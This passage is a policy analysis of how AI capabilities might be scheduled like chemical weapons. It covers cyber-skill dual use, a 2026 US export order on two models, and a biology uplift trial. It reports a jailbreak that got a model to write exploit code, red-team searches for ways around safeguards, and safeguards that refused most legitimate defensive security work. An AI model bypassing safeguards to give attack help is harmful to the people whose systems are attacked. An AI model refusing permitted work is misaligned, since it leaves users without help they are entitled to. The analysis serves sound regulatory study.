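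Under the treaty, members are to take the factors into account, which is closer to weighing them. Invented scores can illustrate how weighting affects the tiers. Each item has a hazard score and a use score out of 10, and its result is the hazard score minus the use score times a weight. Items with a result above 6 go in the top tier, those below 3 go in the bottom tier, and the rest go in the middle.

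| Item | Hazard | Use | Use weighted at 0.2 | Use weighted at 0.5 | Use weighted at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | 10 | 0 | 10 (top) | 10 (top) | 10 (top) |
| Triethanolamine | 2 | 8 | 0.4 (bottom) | −2 (bottom) | −6 (bottom) |
| Software skill | 9 | 10 | 7 (top) | 4 (middle) | −1 (bottom) |

Sarin and triethanolamine stay in the same tiers at all three weights for commercial use, so members of the chemical treaty could agree on most entries without agreeing on how much that use should count. Software skill can fall in any tier depending on the weight, so one government could place it in the highest tier and another in the lowest, even if both accept the same test results.

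Duties to test a model before release or guard it against theft would avoid the conflict, because they fall on the developer and not on ordinary users. Schedule 3 works similarly, since only the makers of a chemical have to declare their plants. But Schedule 1 is so strict because it limits who may hold a chemical and how much of it, and similar limits on AI would affect users.

### Why the two uses cannot be separated

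Thiodiglycol and mustard gas are different substances, so a government can allow one and forbid the other. A model that writes code and finds flaws has a single set of weights, or parameters. The developer can train it to refuse certain requests, but cannot split it into one product that can only repair software and another that can only attack it.

The abilities also seem to improve together. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Using results from METR, a research non-profit, it derived a doubling time of 4.2 months for software work in general, which it calls a related but broader set of skills. One would expect similar rates if a single underlying skill were growing, but the similarity doesn't prove a common cause. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra likewise reported advances in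 coding and in cybersecurity from the same evaluations.

Repairing a flaw involves much of the same work as attacking it. A programmer has to find the flaw, show that it is real, usually by writing a small exploit, and then write and test a repair. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, lists penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), large-scale scanning and the study of malicious software among defensive activities whose techniques can also cause harm.

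Legitimate and harmful uses differ in what the user intends, and the model has little evidence of that. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone planning to repair a program or to attack it. The only sign of good faith is the word "my", which an attacker can also type.

The chemical treaty also depends on purpose, but its inspectors can look for clues to that purpose in the type and quantity of chemicals someone holds. The type of software skill is the same whether the purpose is legitimate or harmful. The closest equivalent to quantity is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones and found that models got further as they used more. OpenAI applies a similar limit when it blocks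 large-scale automated searches for flaws by users outside its vetted-access programme.

Counting tokens, however, is a poor substitute for measuring chemicals in tonnes. A bank that checks all its own software would use a great many tokens, and the number an attacker needs is falling. OpenAI's system card describes a test of reverse-engineering programs without their source code. Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the tasks within four tries, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7 per cent and used about four times as many tokens.

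Theft is also harder to notice. If someone steals a tonne of thiodiglycol, the factory's records may show the loss. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the developer doesn't see the requests sent to the copy or the tokens it uses.

### An illustration: screening 1.2 billion users

If the skill cannot be split into harmful and harmless parts, a company might try to screen all its users and stop those who mean harm. In the following illustration, the number of weekly ChatGPT users comes from OpenAI and the other figures are invented.

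Suppose 1,200 of 1.2 billion users are malicious, or one in a million. A very good screen catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

- True alarms: 1,200 × 0.99 = 1,188.
- False alarms: 1,199,998,800 × 0.001, or about 1.2 million.

About one alarm in a thousand is true, and the screen misses 12 malicious users. Although the screen is accurate, harmless users outnumber malicious ones so heavily that even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. For half of the alarms to be true, the screen could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in a million, a thousandth of the current rate.

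A second check helps, but false alarms can still outnumber true ones. If it keeps 99 per cent of the true alarms and dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones, about 1,176 true alarms and 12,000 false ones remain. This assumes that the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. In Astra's safeguards, a fast filter picks out conversations on sensitive topics, and a slower model then examines them.

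Real safeguards have done worse than the imaginary screen, at least in biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's safeguards and found that they refused 82.9 per cent of the requests they should have refused and 4.7 per cent of the harmless ones. These are rates per request on a biology test, so they can't simply replace the rates per user in the example, but they suggest that 0.1 per cent is optimistic.

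The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens next. In February 2026 OpenAI sent suspicious requests to an older, less capable model, so a programmer flagged by mistake still got an answer. With Astra, a false alarm can slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but the task stops if another company's software is calling the model directly.

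A much larger share of the alarms would be true in a smaller group. If only a million people did security work with the model and all 1,200 malicious users were among them, the same screen would give 1,188 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

### Listing only the attack skills

That suggests an objection to the whole argument. "Software skill" may be too broad an entry, as "organic chemistry" would be for the chemical treaty. Governments could leave coding unlisted and list a narrower ability, such as attacking a network from start to finish. Few people have a lawful reason to do that, so the hazard and commercial-use criteria would both support putting it in the top tier.

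OpenAI's experience gives this reply some support. OpenAI tells customers that GPT-5.5 with vetted access can handle the vast majority of legitimate defensive work. More specialised access matters only for work that needs offensive capabilities, such as penetration testing and red teaming, in which a team acts as an attacker. The company can also withhold the most dangerous help from nearly everyone. In a test of arbitrary cybersecurity requests, many outside the scope of OpenAI's defensive programme, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent, even for vetted users.

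But the few lawful users need what the list would restrict. A penetration tester has to be able to carry out an attack to tell a client whether it would work. OpenAI measured how much of this work Astra completed under its ordinary safeguards and with vetted access. The rate for writing an exploit to show that a flaw is real rose from 2.4 per cent under ordinary safeguards to 92 per cent with vetted access, and the rate for red teaming rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. The ordinary safeguards blocked most of this defensive work along with the attacks.

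A narrow entry would therefore resemble the one for saxitoxin. The treaty's members could ease the rules for small shipments of that poison, but a penetration test can't be reduced to a harmless amount, because the tester needs the whole attack to work. The exemption would have to depend on something else, such as written permission from the network's owner. A company could sometimes check for that permission, but it would be checking the user's circumstances rather than the capability, which would be the same with or without permission.

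The entry would also be hard to define. A network attack is a series of steps, many of them ordinary on their own, such as listing the machines on a network or reading a configuration file. OpenAI's system card warns that users can combine individually permissible steps, across several sessions and accounts, into a harmful whole. The full attack further requires the ability to plan and keep going for hours, which customers also want for long programming jobs.

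A list of AI capabilities would also need a pass mark. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April and 6 of 10 in May. The list's drafters would have to decide what success rate counts as having the capability, and how many tokens the model may use. Governments would then have to retest the model whenever its developer updated it, whereas sarin's toxicity has not changed since negotiators listed it.

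A narrow list could still be useful when a model runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can refuse the listed help, watch for attempts to get around the refusals, and make exceptions for people it has checked. These measures are imperfect. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a test designed to trick it into giving harmful cybersecurity help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms found no serious way past Astra's full set of safeguards, but OpenAI's own searches found some new ways around them, which it then worked to block.

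None of this works for a model with open weights, which its developer has published for anyone to run and alter. A government could still punish an attack, but no company could refuse the request or check who was making it. OpenAI predicted in February 2026 that several providers would soon offer models with strong cybersecurity skills, some of them with open weights. Restricting the narrow skill in such a model would mean restricting publication of the whole model, including everything in it that ordinary programmers use.

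## The June 2026 US export control on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two general-purpose models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because it was worried about one of their skills. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security work.

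The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued the order in a letter on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. That night Anthropic shut both models down for everyone but kept its other models available.

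On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 stayed restricted in practice because Anthropic was still consulting the government about which other Glasswing partners should get it.

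### The disputed jailbreak

The first letter did not explain the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had used a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

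David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, defended the restriction. He said the jailbreak had breached the guardrails between the consumer product and the full abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, he also said the government had acted "reluctantly" and would lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. But an unnamed official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks, so a patch alone would not be enough.

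Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws minor. It reported that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit. If that is right, denying foreigners access to Fable 5 did not deny them any capability described in Amazon's report.

Anthropic had a stake in that result, but the government said it had its own evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says researchers at the same centre tested Fable 5's old and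 new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

Both sides could accept everything in Amazon's report and still disagree about the order. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by its output, which weaker models could also produce, while Sacks focused on the safeguard it had bypassed, because that safeguard kept Fable 5's users from the abilities of Mythos 5. Bypassing a safeguard in a narrow case does not prove that it can be bypassed broadly. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a broad range of harmful help, but it also thought that someone would probably find one eventually.

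### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Export Administration Regulations govern what US companies may send abroad. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

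The letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers items at risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Yet the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers so widely.

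The order also relied on the concept of a deemed export. If a US company gives controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the law treats this as sending it to that person's home country. But it is unclear what Anthropic gives a user who types a question and reads the answer. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considered three possibilities: the model's weights, its answers, or any access to it.

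The weights are clearly technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect foreign employees who work with them but not ordinary users.

The export control might cover the models' answers, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and help with a cyberattack might qualify. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named the two models and did not mention their answers. The letter also did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone develop or use.

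Controlling all access matches what the order did but has the weakest legal support. The Bureau advised in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

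The government could answer that access lets people copy a model indirectly through distillation, which means asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to working back from a program's object code, the form a computer runs, to its source code. An engineer can do this with a lot of work, yet the regulations do not treat releasing object code as a deemed export of the source code.

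Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Judging by the published text, the department had a fair claim to control the model weights but a weak claim to control every conversation with the models.

### Why everyone lost access

The government was worried about attacks on software and wanted to keep foreigners from using the models. But Americans who used Fable 5 for harmless tasks, such as translating a letter, also lost access.

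Harmless uses stopped because the licence requirement applied to the whole model. Translating a letter required the same licence as writing an exploit, and Anthropic could not simply remove the model's ability to carry out attacks.

American users lost access because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many requests reach a model through other companies' products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that a business might breach the rule if a foreign employee used an internal tool that passed requests to Fable 5. To obey the order while serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of its customers' staff.

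The penalties also gave Anthropic a reason to shut out everyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 million foreigners tried to use Fable 5 and a nationality check stopped 99.9 per cent of them. Each of the 100,000 who got through could put the company in breach, while turning away Americans broke no law. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that the complete shutdown may have served a political purpose. It gave American customers a reason to complain to Washington. With several months' notice Anthropic might have built a workable check, so the episode does not prove that nationality rules are impossible.

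The second letter supports the practical explanation. Once Anthropic had a list of approved organisations, it could start restoring Mythos 5 to them, including their foreign staff. A hosted model's physical chokepoint is its developer's servers, and the R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where such chokepoints exist. Anthropic cut off access at its servers within hours, but it had no way to cut off some customers while still serving others.

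### What the government got in return

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the settlement still hindered ordinary programmers after the order had ended.

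Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments. Anthropic said it would also give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

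None of this removed the models' underlying skill. The order had named two models, but the government lifted it in return for a better filter and more cooperation from the company. "They've done what we asked," Lutnick said in September, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### The costs and the case for the order

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the order on 23 June. The company depended on Fable 5 and had some developers in Canada. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reported that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That description comes from a litigant, and Opus 4.8 was available throughout, but the company had no chance to prepare. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued.

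The order also hurt people defending networks. Axios reported that losing the models had weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. Rozenshtein warned that restricting Anthropic's foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. In Europe, some lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

The best argument for the government's order is that it was fast. Writing a public rule takes time, a jailbreak can spread quickly, and by the government's account Anthropic had already refused to act. Even Mayer Brown, which doubted the legal theory, accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. If Fable 5's safeguards had been close to failing, 18 days without the model would have been a small loss. But the absence of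 a known attack during the shutdown does not prove that the order prevented one.

Kessler told Congress that, unlike a licence application, an "is informed" letter did not need review by other departments. He also said that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow President Trump's executive order of 2 June. The order had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Companies that saw a rival lose its main product overnight may feel pressure to take part.

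Members of Congress from both parties wanted to know what standard the department had applied. In an 18 June letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four of them asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer, whether the department had tested every model the same way, and what would lead it to lift the restriction. A published schedule with listing criteria would have answered much of this in advance.

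Because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, this one formal order is too little evidence to show whether it acted out of concern about the models' capabilities or hostility to the company. The administration had already moved to blacklist Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. However, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

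### The earlier rule on model weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had taken a more general approach. It would have controlled exports of closed models' weights, which developers keep private, if training had used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers could therefore know in advance whether the rule applied to them. Open-weight models fell outside the rule. Reddie notes that nobody can realistically contain a model's spread after publication.

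The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The Bureau did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, but said in the meantime that it would not enforce it. The rule's written control on model weights was therefore still in place in June 2026, but the government sent a private letter instead of using it.

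The old rule controlled model weights, which is useful against a company that sends copies of its model abroad. Enforcing it would not have fixed the problem Amazon reported, because anyone with an account could use the jailbreak.

The regulation that repealed the rule in November extended export controls to one kind of remote access, the use of advanced chips in data centres. It applies when a data centre supplies more than a stated amount of processing power to companies based in China and certain other places. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a significant shift from the Bureau's earlier view of cloud services. The Bureau could set those limits because processing power is measurable and the companies have known headquarters. The June order contained no comparable measure of what a model can do.

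### What a schedule should list

An entry on a schedule of AI hazards could name any of four things, and each would have had a different effect in June:

| What the schedule lists | What it would have covered in June | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | Copies sent abroad and foreign staff who handle the weights | Misses people who use the model online |
| A capability, such as writing exploits | That kind of help from any company's model | Someone has to judge each request and set a pass mark for tests |
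| A model by name | Every use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Stops harmless uses and misses rival models with the same skill |
| A model with its safeguards | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as separate entries | The right tier can change when someone finds a jailbreak or the developer changes a filter |

Listing a model by name is quick, and the government chose it for that reason or a similar one. The listing was too broad because it stopped translation and spreadsheet work. It was also too narrow, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 stayed on sale even though Anthropic said both could reproduce the flaws and exploit described in Amazon's report.

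A hosted model is better classified together with its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights but give different help to an unvetted user. Safeguards work roughly like the dilution that exempts weak mixtures from US chemical rules. The comparison fails when someone finds a jailbreak, because a user can then bypass the safeguards from a keyboard, whereas concentrating a chemical takes equipment and material.

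Regulators would therefore need to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The draft Anthropic described in June did not set a score at which a government should step in, and the companies writing it would be grading failures in their own products.

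A schedule would have to classify an open-weight model by what it can do without safeguards, since users can remove them. The schedule would then cover models based on their capabilities, and safeguards would reduce the duties only where the developer still controls access.

Existing export law would allow a published entry of this kind. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could identify the technical parameters that worry it and put them in a holding category on its control list, so that every developer would know the threshold. Lutnick's letter of 12 June named two products but gave no parameters.

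## The biology laboratory trial: ranking by added help to an attacker

When the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Its argument was about marginal uplift, the extra success a person gains from an AI model compared with using the resources they already had. Governments could rank AI capabilities by uplift instead of weighing hazard against commercial use. They would need to measure it, and one of the most careful attempts took place in a biology laboratory in 2025.

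### How to calculate uplift

The calculation starts with a task that an attacker would have to complete. Let p₀ be the share of people who succeed with their existing resources, and p₁ the share who succeed when they also have the AI model. The existing resources, such as internet search or older models, are the baseline. Uplift can be a difference or a ratio:

- difference = p₁ − p₀
- ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

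If 2 per cent of people succeed without the model and 6 per cent succeed with it, the difference is 4 percentage points and the ratio is 3. If the rates are 40 and 44 per cent, the difference is still 4 points but the ratio is 1.1. A ratio can make a tiny change look large, since going from one success in a million to three is also a tripling. The difference is a better guide to how many extra attacks succeed, because 4 points means four more successes per 100 attempts whatever the starting rate.

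Neither figure takes account of how many people try or how much damage they do. A third formula adds both:

- expected added harm = number of attempts × (p₁ − p₀) × harm per success

With ten attempts a year, a 4-point difference in success rate and 500 deaths per successful attack, the expected added harm is 10 × 0.04 × 500, or 200 deaths a year. This assumes that the model changes only the chance of success. If it also attracts more attackers or makes each attack worse, the added harm is the total expected harm with the model minus the total without it.

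None of these formulas includes commercial use, so mass use doesn't lower a capability's rank. A dangerous subject doesn't raise it either. Millions of students might ask a model how phosgene damages the lungs, but textbooks already explain this, so the model's uplift to an attacker is close to zero. A government that ranked by uplift could leave most biology teaching in the bottom tier without debating its value.

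The conflict between hazard and legitimate use returns when a capability would greatly help an attacker and also has many legitimate users, as software skill may. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue that no benefit could justify an "intolerable" risk, but that regulators should give guidance on weighing benefits against lower risks. A schedule built on their advice would apply the commercial-use criterion only below the top tier.

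### The trial and its results

From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting five biology tasks without human guidance. Together, the tasks used a harmless stand-in to model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.

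The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group did better just because its members were more able. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The internet group could watch YouTube and read discussion forums, but a firewall blocked all known AI tools. Participants received a goal for each task and had to work out the method themselves. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

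The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed them. The table compares this result with the forecasts and with the result for growing cells, the task on which AI seemed to help most.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
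| Core sequence, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core sequence, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, participants who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, the uplift was slightly negative, with a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a ratio of 0.79. This is weak evidence that the model reduced success, because the two groups were only one success apart. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the model cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

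So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial with these completion rates would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect, rising to 73 per cent if AI had tripled the odds. The result therefore counts against the large effect the forecasters expected, but it is weak evidence against a doubling.

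Hong and colleagues also built a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any positive effect was 85.5 per cent. Their estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, even though the observed ratio was below 1, because the model also used data from tasks that more people had completed. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered.

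The AI group also made more progress on tasks it did not finish. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it successfully grew cells about six days sooner. A real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks, so faster progress might eventually have led to a higher success rate.

### What the trial can say about today's models

By mid-2025, AI models were outscoring experts on some written biology tests. A regulator who ranked the models by those scores would have greatly overestimated how much they helped novices in the laboratory. The trial measured what inexperienced people could do with a model's answers, which the written tests did not cover.

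The trial suggests some reasons for the gap. The models often made mistakes on one of the harder tasks, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. About 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

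Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be in a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy materials, and never had to combine their separate tasks into one project. Some tasks were also simplified. Other features may have held the AI group back. Its members had only four hours of training in using AI and no specialised biology models or automated equipment.

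The models are also old now. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available with only days left. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The result is good evidence about novices using the AI of summer 2025, but it provides little evidence about Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra, or about a trained biologist using any model.

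A ranking that relied on such trials would lag behind the newest models. This trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Developers can release several models in that time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over the design. Governments that wanted trials for every important model would have to decide who pays for them and whether a release must wait for the result.

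### From a success rate to a tier

Even after measuring uplift, evaluators need a cut-off to place a model in a tier. Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguish detectable, substantial and severe increases in risk. They would not penalise an increase merely because a test can detect it, since that would give developers a reason not to test. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they set the limit at "substantial" to leave a margin of safety before "severe".

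Here, "substantial" means a rise of at least 25 percentage points in an attacker's chance of success at any relevant stage. An alternative version measures the rise against the gap between novices and experts. If novices score 20 per cent on a task and experts score 80, a model that brings novices to 50 has closed half the gap, which counts as substantial. The rise must also be at least 10 points, so that a small rise doesn't qualify just because the gap is narrow.

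The models in the biology trial fall short of the 25-point threshold. Even at the top of the confidence interval, AI would multiply the internet group's 6.6 per cent by 2.62, to about 17 per cent, a rise of about 11 points. The 13.5-point rise for growing cells is also below the threshold. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling, but it still gives evidence about a threshold this high.

The example also shows a weakness in the threshold. A model that raised the chance of a successful biological attack from 1 to 20 per cent would multiply it by 20 but stay below the threshold, because the difference is 19 points. That rise would be alarming for an attack that could kill a great many people. An expert who already succeeds 80 per cent of the time can gain at most 20 points, so no model could cross the threshold by helping that expert. A cut-off based on expected added harm would avoid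 both problems, but someone would have to estimate the number of attempts and the deaths from each success.

Companies have used similar ideas in their own safety frameworks, with different cut-offs. According to Raman and colleagues, Anthropic had a "yellow line" at a 25-point rise in the accuracy of an attack plan and a "red line" where a non-expert reaches the level of a human expert. Anthropic described the red line as a "substantial" lowering of barriers, but Raman and colleagues use "substantial" for a level roughly equal to the yellow line. OpenAI's 2023 framework put easier access to public information at the lowest level. Its higher levels covered help with creating threats and, at the top, automation of a whole attack.

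Some company thresholds have since become less exact. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria and found that Google DeepMind had replaced a description of particular weapons-related abilities with "uplift in reference scenarios". The new wording identifies uplift as the thing to measure, but a regulator could not use it to assign a tier without knowing the scenarios, the baseline and how large a rise matters. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

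### The same model in three tiers

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the cut-off. In this invented example, a model is in the top tier if it raises attackers' success rate by at least 25 percentage points, in the middle tier if it raises it by at least 10, and in the bottom tier otherwise. With the new model, 36 per cent of attackers succeed.

| Baseline | Success at baseline | Difference made by the new model | Tier |
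|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search without AI | 10% | 26 points | Top |
| Last year's models | 22% | 14 points | Middle |
| Current open-weight models | 30% | 6 points | Bottom |

The new model and its users are the same in every row. If a rival publishes a stronger open-weight model, the new model's uplift over open models falls, even though attackers are no worse off and may be better off.

Even "internet search" is ambiguous, because search engines now show summaries written by AI. Hong and colleagues had to block these summaries to keep their internet group free of AI. People outside the trial would have to go out of their way to avoid them. A baseline without AI is clear and stable, but it matches the resources of fewer people each year.

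### Whether to count what is already available

Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a model with other models can be useful, but object to relying on that comparison alone. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass while the total risk keeps growing.

Suppose 10 per cent of attackers succeed with search alone, and each of five releases adds 6 percentage points, bringing the success rate to 40 per cent. Each model belongs in the bottom tier when compared with the previous release, but the fifth belongs in the top tier when compared with search, because it adds 30 points. A limit on the ratio has the same defect. If each release may multiply the success rate by 1.2, five releases raise it from 10 to about 25 per cent, and the increases get larger each time.

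Raman and colleagues worry most about open weights, which a company cannot withdraw the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Releasing an open model on the mistaken judgement that it adds little help to an attacker therefore cannot be undone, and the model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. They also argue that an unaddressed danger does not justify adding to it.

One argument for counting what is already available is that if attackers can get equivalent help elsewhere, withholding one model prevents few attacks and deprives its legitimate users of a product. Anthropic reasoned this way in its reply about Fable 5. Another argument, which Stelling and colleagues attribute to the Frontier Model Forum, is that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

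Several companies have written comparisons of this kind into their frameworks. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate it.

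These provisions make each company's standards depend on the others'. If one company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, the others can treat that model as part of the baseline and relax their own safeguards. Each decision may be reasonable for the company that makes it, but the combined result can be worse than any of them would have chosen. Companies would find it hard to prevent this on their own, which is a reason for governments to set the baseline.

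One possible compromise is to fix the baseline at a date. Anthropic's October 2024 policy referred to information on the web as of about 2023. A fixed date stops the total added help from rising unnoticed, because the assessment of each new model includes the whole rise since then. But a model can then be ranked in a high tier for help that anyone can already get.

A government could use both comparisons, but for different decisions. The rise in attackers' success rate since a fixed date would determine a model's tier, and with it duties such as testing and security. The comparison with current models would help decide whether to block a particular release. In the table of three baselines, the new model would be in the top tier because attackers' success rate is now 26 percentage points higher than it was with search. But blocking the model would only lower that rate from 36 to 30 per cent,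 so the government might do more good by improving defences.

### Estimating uplift in cyberattacks

A laboratory trial measures one attacker's chance of success. Expected harm also depends on the number of attackers, how often they try and how much damage they cause. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate all four for cyberattacks. Its nine scenarios range from email fraud by amateurs to theft of secrets by top state agencies.

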